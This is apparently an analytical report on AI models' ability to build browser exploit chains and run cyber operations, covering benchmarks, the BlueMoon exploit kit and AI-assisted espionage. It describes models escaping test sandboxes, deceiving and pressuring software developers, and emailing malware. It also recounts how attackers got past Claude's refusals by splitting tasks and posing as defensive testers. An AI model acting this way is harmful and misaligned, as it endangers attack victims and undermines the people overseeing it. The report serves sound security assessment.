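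Until someone can match a published document to one of those hashes, the claim about the kernel rests on Anthropic's word. To settle what the model can do, the document would need to include the code and show which versions of the browser and operating system the chain worked on, how often it worked, and who wrote each stage.

### Twenty hours of human help

A week after Anthropic's announcement, a researcher at the security company Hacktron tried something similar with a Claude Opus model that anyone could pay to use. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how much help the model needed.

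The target was the copy of Chromium inside Discord, a chat program. Many desktop programs include their own copy of Chromium and are slow to update it, and Discord's was nine major versions behind. Discord's main window also ran without the process sandbox, so the attack needed only two exploits, one for V8 and one for V8's own sandbox. The researcher ran the test on an equally old copy of Chrome with the process sandbox switched off. The work took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The resulting exploit opened the computer's calculator, the usual way to show that an attacker could have run any program.

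The researcher didn't explain V8 to the model or write any of the exploit, and describes the job as noticing when the model was repeating itself, ending hopeless sessions and suggesting better targets. The help with targets mattered, because most of the budget went on 27 failed approaches over 22 sessions. The researcher eventually chose the V8 flaw after seeing from the model's work that it was usable, which the model hadn't noticed. The researcher also chose the second flaw, an already public way out of V8's sandbox.

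Hacktron's result was an n-day attack without the hardest step, an escape from the process sandbox. An attacker would also have needed a way to get hostile code onto Discord's own pages. The researcher thinks a full chain, including the sandbox escape, was possible in theory, but ran out of patience guiding the model.

The experiment is more worrying because the V8 flaw was so recent that the first-stage exploit accidentally also worked on the researcher's everyday copy of Chrome, which was waiting for an update. There was no public exploit for the flaw, and the model had worked from Google's published fix, as an attacker using the patch gap would.

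### Forty-one flaws in Chrome's engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), published in May, is the best public comparison of models. It tested nine of them on 41 V8 flaws that Google had already fixed. Seunghyun Lee is an experienced browser security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. David Brumley works there and at Bugcrowd, a security company that also sells training exercises to AI developers.

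For each flaw, the model got a short description, the fix, and V8's source code from before the fix. An attacker has much the same material during the patch gap, so this is a fairly realistic test of such an attack. V8's sandbox and its other standard defences were on. The model had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, and three separate attempts at each flaw.

Lee and Brumley checked exploits for 16 abilities in five tiers, rather than recording only whether they worked. In the lowest tier, the exploit reaches the faulty code, and in the second it triggers the flaw. In the third, it can find, forge or change things inside V8's sandbox. In the fourth, it can read or write memory outside that sandbox, or at least learn where things are in that memory. In the top tier, it takes over the program and runs its own code.

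A program did all the grading and was hard to cheat. For instance, to prove that an exploit could read memory outside the sandbox, the model had to return a random number that the grader had just put there. The grader ran each check three times, rearranging memory each time, and the exploit had to pass every time. These repeated checks caught 429 submissions that contained a memory address copied from an earlier run.

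The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier in at least one of its three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained abilities inside V8's sandbox | Got past V8's sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
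| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's strongest model in the test, and Codex is its software for running its models on programming tasks. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are Chinese models.

Several models could corrupt memory inside V8's sandbox, but only Mythos Preview regularly escaped it. After escaping, it ran its own code on 18 of 21 flaws. It also succeeded on several types of flaw, whereas the other models made most of their progress on one type that is comparatively easy to reason about.

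Some figures that have circulated since differ from these. Brumley wrote in a company post for Bugcrowd that GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox on around half of the flaws, but he and Lee reported two in their paper. With Codex or extra prompting, GPT-5.5 gained abilities inside the sandbox on about half, so he probably confused the two tiers. He also wrote that GPT-5.5 ran its own code on two flaws, instead of the one reported in the paper. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also gives two, taken from the benchmark's online leaderboard, which may include a later run.

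Lee and Brumley repeated the test with automatic prompts that told a model to submit its work, wrap up, or carry on if it had stopped early. Mythos Preview then succeeded on 16 flaws, slightly fewer than before, but they weren't all the same ones. Cheng and colleagues combine the results of both versions and report 21 out of 41. That is a fair count of the flaws the model can exploit at all, but the model had twice as many attempts.

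Mythos Preview cost much more per attempt than GPT-5.5 with Codex but about the same per working exploit, as far as GPT-5.5's single success allows a comparison. The Decoder reported that the full Mythos Preview run cost about $36,428, against roughly $3,075 for GPT-5.5 with Codex, and suggested that OpenAI might close the gap by spending more. The $36,428 figure matches the version with extra prompts. In the main version, Mythos Preview's 123 attempts at $204 each come to about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw on which the model ran its own code. By the paper's figures, GPT-5.5 with Codex cost about $1,200 for its one success.

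A bigger budget might not have helped GPT-5.5 much. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models failed with widely varying amounts of their budget left, rather than mostly at the 300-turn limit, as you would expect if they were running out of time. They conclude that these models lacked the necessary reasoning, which a bigger budget wouldn't supply. That seems right for the budgets they tried, but no model in this test got ten times as many turns.

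The models could have seen exploits for some of these flaws in their training data, since the flaws were public. Lee and Brumley don't rule this out, though a memorised exploit with fixed addresses would have failed their checks. The exploits Mythos Preview wrote are the best evidence against memorisation. One was for a flaw that had no public exploit. Another worked almost every time, while the known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the approach this exploit used with the person who wrote an existing one, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

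Brumley thinks Mythos Preview performs like a well-trained specialist in exploiting complicated software. He considers it better than he would expect most security researchers to be on a target like V8, but below the very best human experts. He has a business interest in AI developers taking this sort of work seriously, but the scores support him. Without help, the model exploited 18 of 41 flaws to run its own code, a skill that takes people years to learn.

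This test didn't cover everything a state team does. As in the Firefox test, the engine ran as a separate program, so the top tier corresponds to control of one browser tab, and an attacker would still have to escape Chrome's process sandbox. Lee and Brumley also left out the work of making an exploit usable in a real attack, such as hiding from security software and coping with an unknown version of the browser. And they chose flaws that experts already knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. An attacker watching Chromium's public code has to work out which of many fixes points to a flaw worth exploiting, and Hacktron's model did worst at that step.

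The test was also not fully independent, because Anthropic ran the trials of its own models. It sent the results and full transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who checked them. The automatic grader and complete transcripts would make a success hard to fake.

A larger benchmark from the same month, ExploitGym, gives a similar ranking. It covers 898 fixed flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, with a limit of two hours per flaw and many defences switched off. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code through the intended flaw in 157 cases, against 15 for Opus 4.6. When any flaw counted, the totals were 226 and 36. The 157 is only 17% of the set, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way, and Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of those. Most of the flaws are not in browsers, so the result mainly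 shows that the improvement since Opus 4.6 wasn't limited to the 41 flaws in the other benchmark.

### Newer models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says it equals or beats Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox 147 test.

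The same system card reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. This is a small sign of progress in getting past sandboxes, but the incident did not involve a browser, and Anthropic rated it low in severity.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes that model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already moving fast. AISI used hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on networks, which don't directly measure what the model can do to browsers. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

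In July, AISI tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and safety features off, and the two models attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 malicious actions listed in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Cimpanu, 2026). It tried to slip harmful code into a public software project, created fake accounts to pressure the developers to accept it, and emailed malware to two people. These actions relied on deceiving people, not on a browser exploit.

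None of the tests described here includes the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. It is safest to treat the April and May results as a minimum for what the best models can now do. They are a poor guide to how the companies compare today, because GPT-5.5 is several versions old. Anthropic's lead on V8 in May may have shrunk or disappeared since.

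### Were the April claims marketing?

When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely, some people called it a marketing stunt. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a company that sells AI models benefits when people think they are powerful, and the most dramatic evidence was a pair of hashes. Readers who overlook the footnote about the missing sandbox will also find the figure of 181 exploits more impressive than it is.

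GPT-5.5's release didn't cause a disaster, but that is little evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Some sceptics compared the two models because GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and that both models were already near the maximum score on several of the tests. ExploitBench was hard enough to show a difference between the models, and GPT-5.5 could rarely get past V8's sandbox.

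Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber test results into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend. The 90% interval is wide, at three to 13 months, but even the low end is a sizeable jump. The index put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the evidence of a leap is strongest for that skill.

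The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported far more serious vulnerabilities after the announcement, with May's total 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, found one minor vulnerability and four false alarms in the results of a Mythos Preview scan. Their lead developer saw no sign that the model did better than the AI tools they had used before.

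Cimpanu argues that later events rebut the charge of marketing. Besides the AISI incident, he points to OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and to Anthropic models that broke into three organisations. These incidents show that the danger was not wholly invented, because the models can cause real damage outside a laboratory. But they are weak evidence about browsers, because a model can break into a company without attacking a browser.

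For browsers, ExploitBench is the better evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic made up Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. Two researchers outside Anthropic designed the test, a program graded it, and Mythos Preview did what no other model tested could do regularly. That result makes the suspicion hard to defend. But no such test has checked the claim that matters most for comparison with state teams, which is that a web page took an attacker all the way to the kernel. This claim is more believable than it was in April because outsiders have now seen the model do the hardest part of the first stage, but Anthropic's staff helped with the rest, and only they know how much.

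## Did AI help build the browser exploits that spies used in 2026?

AI probably helped build BlueMoon, the exploit kit that several espionage groups used against Chrome in August and September 2026, but nobody has proved it. The kit's code is full of notes that look like leftovers from work with an AI agent. But a hurried human team could have left the same notes. The part of the kit that broke out of Chrome's process sandbox also dates from 2025, which is probably too early for an AI model to have written it.

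### Three weeks from public fix to attack

On 7 August 2026, a fix for a flaw in V8 appeared in Chromium's public source code. On 28 August, Proofpoint saw the Chinese group APT31 sending people links to a page that exploited the flaw. Ordinary Chrome users couldn't install the fix until 3 September.

Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked backwards from the public fix. If so, the work took three weeks at most. Mark Kelly, a threat researcher at the company, told Martin that leaving a fix exposed for four weeks used to be reasonable, because attackers rarely turned one into a working exploit in that time. "That seems to no longer be the case," he said.

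BlueMoon used three flaws in sequence.

| Where the flaw was | What it let the attacker do | When users could install a fix |
|---|---|---|
| V8's compiler | Read and change memory inside V8's sandbox | 3 September |
| V8's sandbox | Run the attacker's own code in the renderer | 8 September |
| Windows kernel | Get out of Chrome's process sandbox and start a program | 8 September |

After taking over the renderer, the kit checked the computer's version of Windows and continued only if its last exploit worked on that version. The exploit worked on several releases of Windows 10, the first release of Windows 11 and two server editions. Microsoft no longer supports most of these, although a sizeable minority of desktop computers still run Windows 10. On any other version, including current releases of Windows 11, the attack stopped inside the renderer.

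The chain needed all three exploits, so the Chrome update of 3 September stopped it on any computer that installed the update, even though the other two flaws stayed open for another five days. IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026) describes the flaws as freshly patched, which makes the attack sound easier to avoid than it was, because Chrome users had no update to install for the first six days.

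The attacks peaked on 2 and 3 September, just before the update came out, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days*. Proofpoint still saw attacks on 8 September, by which time the kit could work only on browsers without the first fix.

A test by the security company Volexity confirmed that the chain of three exploits worked from start to finish, at least on a suitable machine. Volexity deliberately infected a virtual machine with the kit. The attackers used the machine, realised that someone was monitoring it and tried to cover their tracks. The post describing the test, *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 3* (2026), is mostly an advertisement for Volexity's forensic software.

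### Who used it, and against whom

Proofpoint identified four groups. Volexity, which investigated separately, also saw APT31's malware and described two groups under its own names. In the table, "UNK" marks a group that Proofpoint hasn't watched long enough to give a permanent name, and "UTA" is Volexity's label.

| Group | First seen | Targets | Bait in the email | What the kit installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
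| APT31 | 28 August | American non-profits, mining companies and commodity traders | Students asking about internships, an Asian studies conference | A browser extension posing as Google's Gemini |
| UTA0560 | 1 September | Non-profits | A malicious link | Different malware from APT31's |
| UNK_LateNight | 2 September | American aerospace companies | Requests for price quotations | ShadowPad, a backdoor common among Chinese state groups |
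| UNK_DoubleCheck | 2 September | A manufacturer in Vietnam | A vaccination appointment | A program that fetched further malware |
| UNK_QuietRacket | 3 September | Government, consulting and finance in Indonesia and Singapore | Indonesian conferences | Custom malware |
| UTA0565 | 3 September | Asian government bodies | An appeal for a jailed Hong Kong activist | CLEANGULP, a previously unknown backdoor |

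APT31 has the best-documented link to a government. In 2024 the United States indicted several people it accused of working for the group, and said the group spied for a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security. Some targets received several friendly messages before one with a link. A browser extension then recorded what they typed, copied the cookies that kept them logged in to websites, and took screenshots.

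The six labels may refer to fewer than six groups, because security companies name groups independently and can give the same group different names. But the malware differed between labels, and Martin reports that Proofpoint suspected two groups beyond its four, which could be the two that Volexity described. A fair estimate is four to six groups, though there may be others that no one has detected.

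Proofpoint suspects or is confident that three of its four groups are connected to China. It hasn't attributed the fourth, UNK_DoubleCheck, to any country, though Kelly said it wasn't ruling China out. UNK_DoubleCheck sent its emails from a hacked account belonging to a government in Southeast Asia.

All these attacks were one-click, and few targets are known. CyberScoop reports that Proofpoint had directly seen attempts to infect fewer than 20 organisations by 9 September, though Kelly thought the true number was probably much higher.

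UTA0565 put the most effort into disguising its attacks, building copies of real websites that included an American think tank's site and a news site about China. Cash and Lancaster (2026), in *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2*, report that the fake think-tank site loaded most of its content from the real one and ran BlueMoon in an invisible frame. The group also replaced the kit's conspicuous last step with a less noticeable way of starting the malware. Kapko (2026), in *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects*, reports that Volexity considered this a technical improvement on the earlier attacks.

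But UTA0565 did not change the difficult parts. The component that examined the computer and the one that attacked the Windows kernel were identical to those in the earlier attacks, and the logic of the browser exploits was the same. So the group could use and even improve BlueMoon without being able to write a browser exploit. Any AI help would have gone to whoever wrote the kit, and we can infer little about that person or team from the skill or nationality of the kit's users.

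### The signs of AI help

Exploit developers usually include as little explanation as possible in the code they give customers, since anyone who captures it can read it. BlueMoon's developer included plenty of explanation, and Proofpoint found four kinds of evidence in the kit's JavaScript that are consistent with the use of an AI agent.

The comments in the code record many rounds of debugging, including why earlier attempts failed, what the developer changed in response, and which constraints later changes must meet. A human expert may keep notes like this, but rarely in such detail or in the finished product. People who program with AI agents often have the agent write such notes, because otherwise it can forget why it made a change and undo it.

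One comment refers to a handover document containing the history of the work and the reasons behind it. AI agents often write such summaries for their next session, or for a different model taking over, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once and a new session normally starts without the text of the last one. Proofpoint reports the reference but not the document itself, which would probably show whether AI helped build the exploits if anyone obtained it.

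The kit also keeps unusually detailed logs of each attempt and includes a request for the tester to "send the full log back". This suggests that whoever wrote the code couldn't watch it run on the test computer. The tester may have been pasting error messages into a chatbot and getting new versions to try, or a developer and a tester may have been working in different offices.

Finally, the name v8CTF appears in the heading of the code's log and in a counter that tracks repeated attempts. v8CTF is a challenge in which Google rewards researchers who can exploit V8. Proofpoint can't tell whether the developer built the exploits for the challenge or used it as a cover story. AI companies train their models to refuse requests to build attack tools, but a model might be more likely to help with what looks like an entry for a legitimate contest. The developer may also have started from somebody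 else's contest entry, in which case the references have nothing to do with AI.

Proofpoint says that none of these signs is conclusive on its own. Together they are weaker evidence than four separate clues would be, because they partly share an explanation that doesn't involve AI. A contractor rushing out a kit for several customers might well write detailed logs, ask testers to send them back, prepare a handover document and forget to delete the comments.

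I would still expect a human contractor's comments to look different. These comments keep a running record of failed attempts and give instructions for future changes. It is hard to see why a contractor would write that for customers, who needed to know little more than how to set the download address.

Tests from earlier in the year also make AI help plausible. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of BlueMoon's two browser stages on many V8 flaws, and Hacktron's researcher had done something similar with a model anyone could pay for, though with more human help. Kelly told Martin that people on Twitter were already using AI to turn Chromium's fixes into working exploits, and that AI was "pretty good at it".

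This shows that a developer could have used AI for the browser stages by August, but not that one did. China has had people who can write such exploits without AI for years. It seems more likely than not that AI helped, because the comments and the handover document are what an AI-assisted project would leave behind, and the timing fits. The published evidence doesn't show how much it helped. An AI model may have worked out both browser exploits with little guidance, or an expert may have worked them out and had a model write the surrounding code and the log messages.

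It also does not identify a model. The two Chinese models in the May test, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, never got past V8's sandbox. If the developer used AI for that step, it was probably a newer Chinese model or an American one, and the v8CTF references would make sense as a way to avoid refusals from an American model. Both points are guesses, and the second depends on the first.

### What the developer didn't have to do

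Chromium's developers had already found the flaws and fixed them in public, so even if an AI model wrote both browser exploits, it didn't have to find the flaws itself. The exploit developer still had to notice which of many changes fixed an exploitable flaw, but that is much less work than searching V8 for an unknown one.

Proofpoint links to a detailed explanation of the compiler flaw by the researcher who first reported it. If that explanation was published before late August, the developer could have used it as well as the fix.

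The Windows exploit weakens the case that AI was involved much more. The file has a creation date in 2025, and Proofpoint saw no sign of forgery. The exploit also works only on older versions of Windows, and a developer writing a new one in August 2026 would surely have tried to make it work on current versions. Proofpoint concludes that the developer packaged an existing exploit with the new browser exploits.

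AI probably did little of the work on a Windows kernel exploit in 2025. Even in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely managed to exploit Firefox's engine when no sandbox protected it, and the Windows exploit had to work from inside Chrome's renderer.

The Windows exploit was also a zero-day in the strictest sense, because Microsoft had published no fix for the developer to work from. Somebody had found an undisclosed flaw in Windows, written a reliable enough exploit for it and kept it for perhaps a year. BlueMoon's developer either was that person or knew where to get such exploits. This suggests an established supplier who may have used AI to work faster. It is poor evidence that a newcomer with a good AI model can now build a full browser exploit chain.

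The kit's crude last step is harder to interpret. Proofpoint suggests that such careless delivery of a rare kind of exploit chain may reflect the falling cost of making one. People take less care of things that are cheap to replace. But Kelly said the delivery was careless because the developer and the groups were rushing to use the kit before Chrome's update arrived, and rushing would produce the same result with or without AI. UTA0565 improved the last step within a week of the first attack, so the original developer could presumably have done so too with a little more time.

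### How several groups got the same kit

The groups used the same exploit kit rather than each writing their own. Their code was practically identical, down to the variable names and comments, and Kelly told Martin, "There's no way that this is parallel development." Proofpoint found that some groups had repackaged the kit by removing the comments, putting everything into one file or disguising parts of the code, but the underlying exploits and the way the kit loaded them were the same.

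All the known groups were using it within about a week. Nobody outside knows how they got it, and there are three main explanations.

A shared contractor may have supplied the exploits. Recorded Future (2023) describes private developers who supply malware and exploits to several Chinese groups, including groups connected with the army and with the Ministry of State Security. A private developer seems to have sold ShadowPad, the backdoor that UNK_LateNight installed, to several state customers. A contractor would also explain where the old Windows exploit came from, since a business that makes exploits probably has some in stock.

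A state body may instead have distributed the kit. Volexity thinks the wide adoption suggests "a coordinated effort" among Chinese hacking groups, which shared the core of the kit and then customised it. Proofpoint points to earlier attacks on Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint, in which several groups connected with China exploited the same flaws just before patches came out. An intelligence service that expects an exploit to stop working soon has a good reason to give it to every team that can use it.

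The third explanation is an ordinary sale, perhaps to customers in more than one country. DarkSword, the iPhone kit, may have spread this way, since Google saw its users attack targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. An exploit seller normally limits the number of customers because each new user makes discovery more likely. But that risk matters much less when a public fix will ruin the product within weeks anyway, and the seller might then prefer to sell as many copies as possible.

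A common supplier inside China's system looks most likely, because most of the groups seem to be Chinese, they got the kit almost at once, and the same thing has happened before. Whether that supplier was a contractor or a state body is much less clear, and both may have been involved if a ministry bought the kit from a contractor and passed it on. A sale or a leak would become more plausible if UNK_DoubleCheck turned out not to be Chinese. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Exploit Chrome-Windows Zero-Day Chain to Deploy CLEANGULP Malware* (2026) quotes Volexity's warning that the public record reflects only two organisations' observations, so the list of users may be badly incomplete.

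Whichever explanation is right, the evidence is consistent with one developer, or one small team, having built browser exploits with AI once.

### The criminals' exploit of May 2026

Four months before the BlueMoon reports, Google described a case with stronger evidence of AI help but a much simpler exploit. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said this was the first time it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had developed.

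The attackers were criminals who targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web page. The tool uses two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The exploit bypassed the second check. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit.

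One reason for that confidence was a severity score in the code that the model had apparently made up. Security organisations give such scores to flaws they know about, and this flaw was still secret. A criminal has no obvious reason to invent a score for his own exploit, but AI models often add details typical of the kind of document they are writing. The code also had textbook formatting and, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, many explanations like those in teaching materials. The invented score is better evidence of AI use than anything published about BlueMoon.

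Google didn't identify the model the criminals used, but it thought Mythos was unlikely and didn't believe it was its own Gemini, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). If Google is right, a model that didn't have the best test results was good enough to find a new flaw in widely used software.

The criminals planned to attack many systems at once. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attacks, and SiliconANGLE reports that mistakes in the criminals' code probably also hindered them. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they issued a fix.

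In the May case, AI seems to have found a flaw that nobody had reported, but exploiting it only required getting past one check in a login system. BlueMoon's developer, by contrast, started from published fixes but had to corrupt memory in a heavily defended engine, escape its sandbox and make both steps reliable enough to pass control to a third exploit. The May case is therefore good evidence that criminals can use AI to find and exploit zero-days in some software, but very weak evidence about whether they can do the same with browsers.

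The same Google report does make it a little more believable that AI helped with BlueMoon. According to the report, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*, groups connected with China and North Korea had shown "significant interest" in using AI to find vulnerabilities. Showing interest is much less than building a working exploit chain, but it means Chinese groups were already trying to use AI for related work a few months before BlueMoon appeared.

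### Since September

No later browser attack tied to AI appears in the sources consulted for this report. Proofpoint expected more groups, including criminals looking for money, to adopt BlueMoon, and thought other developers would use AI to exploit Chromium's patch gap in the same way. Both may have happened without anyone noticing or reporting it.

The lack of later cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because investigators can recognise AI help only when a developer leaves traces of it. Some of the groups that used BlueMoon had deleted the comments and log messages from their copies. If Proofpoint had captured only those copies, it would have had much less reason to suspect AI.

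## Do AI models match elite state teams across a whole operation?

By September 2026, at least one AI model had built a full exploit chain that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page, which few human teams can do. But a state's hackers also have to get the right person to open the page, make the attack work on a computer they have never seen, stay unnoticed for months, and make what they steal useful to their government. On the public evidence, AI models are close to the best teams at finding and exploiting flaws. They seem weaker at staying unnoticed, and nobody has tested them on some other parts of the job.

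Nobody has published a direct contest between AI models and elite state teams. States don't enter their best hackers in public tests, so every comparison is between a model's measured scores and the state operations that investigators happened to catch.

### From a flaw to a full chain

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built the chain. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. Separately, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

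Anthropic's staff helped Claude Mythos Preview build its web page that reached the kernel. OpenAI makes a stronger claim for Astra. It mentions no such help, and says Astra can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". But OpenAI also calls these tests "expert-led" and doesn't say what the experts did, which browser they chose or how often the exploit chain worked, so its claim is no easier to check than Anthropic's.

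Astra's skill at writing exploits is less in doubt. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of V8 flaws that Mythos Preview had led in May. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it also tested the model on 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports less favorable results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It gave the model 226 tasks on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, but none in the hardest category. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did find and exploit a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that task.

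Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser exploit chain. OpenAI may have spent more on each attempt, given more guidance or picked an easier target. Most likely, Astra can sometimes build a full chain under good conditions but can't do it on demand. An elite team has to build chains more reliably than that, because any browser update may disable the one it is using.

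An attacker also has to make the exploit chain work on strangers' computers, whatever software they run. To handle this, Coruna includes exploits for many different versions. An AI model might be good at such repetitive work, but no published test measures how often its exploits succeed on machines it hasn't seen.

Judging by the public evidence, AI is furthest behind on phones. Irregular describes one flaw that Astra found on an up-to-date phone. It let an app that could already read text messages change or delete them. By contrast, spyware vendors sell exploits that take over the whole phone.

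### The 32-step network

An attacker who controls one computer usually wants to move on to others in the same network. AISI tests this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, and must gain control of all of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as having about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, although *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier paper on the test, estimated 14.

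The network is an easy target. It has no security staff and lacks the defensive tools that many companies run, and a model is not penalized for actions that would raise an alarm.

Models have still improved quickly on it. With 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

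A later version of Mythos Preview finished six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference. The later Mythos Preview also finished three of ten attempts on a second network, built around industrial control systems. No model had completed that network before.

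AISI has since built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every attempt that ran to the end (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), without human help and with their safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only a few months older, failed every time.

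Twelve successes in a row don't prove near-perfect reliability. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of succeeding all 12 times, and all 12 attempts were on the same network. But successes now take less time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 per success, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

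Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI took five months to build and secure the network. Some press coverage wrongly suggested that humans had taken those five months to do what the model did in five hours. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if someone had already broken in. The result is therefore much better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one.

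### Hiding and staying

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The best public number on concealment comes from Irregular's set of 22 small, well-defined tasks. Astra's average success rate on the evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on the network attack tasks.

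Evasion was only one part of a small test, so the exact score deserves little weight. But it is significant that the score hardly changed while the model improved so much at nearly everything else. One possible reason is that a model gets clear feedback on whether a command worked, while an attacker who has been noticed may not find out until the defenders remove him, or ever.

No public test measures how well a model can keep access to a network for a long time. The longest task in AISI's set of timed exercises takes a human expert 12 hours. American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Attackers who stay that long have to keep their access through updates, replaced machines and changed passwords, and decide when to stay inactive.

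### The espionage campaign of 2025

As far as is known, the best-documented real operation run mostly by AI didn't depend on a browser exploit. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

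Human operators chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. To get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a security company on a defensive test.

Claude then inspected each target's systems and identified the most valuable databases. It looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords that gave it further access. It created backdoors, extracted private data, sorted the data by its intelligence value, and documented the attack for later use. At its peak, it made several requests per second, which no human could match.

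Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. The percentage doesn't account for how difficult each task was. Choosing whom to attack and deciding whether to go further take little time, but a mistake in either can make an operation fail. Anthropic also saw only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate may miss planning, preparation and analysis that people did elsewhere.

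Claude made mistakes that would worry an intelligence service, sometimes inventing passwords and sometimes claiming that public information it had found was secret. An invented password wastes a login attempt and may set off an alarm. Mistaking public information for a secret is worse, because an analyst who trusts the claim may pass it on. The campaign shows that AI can sort stolen data quickly, but Anthropic doesn't say how often either mistake happened, so it doesn't show that the results are reliable.

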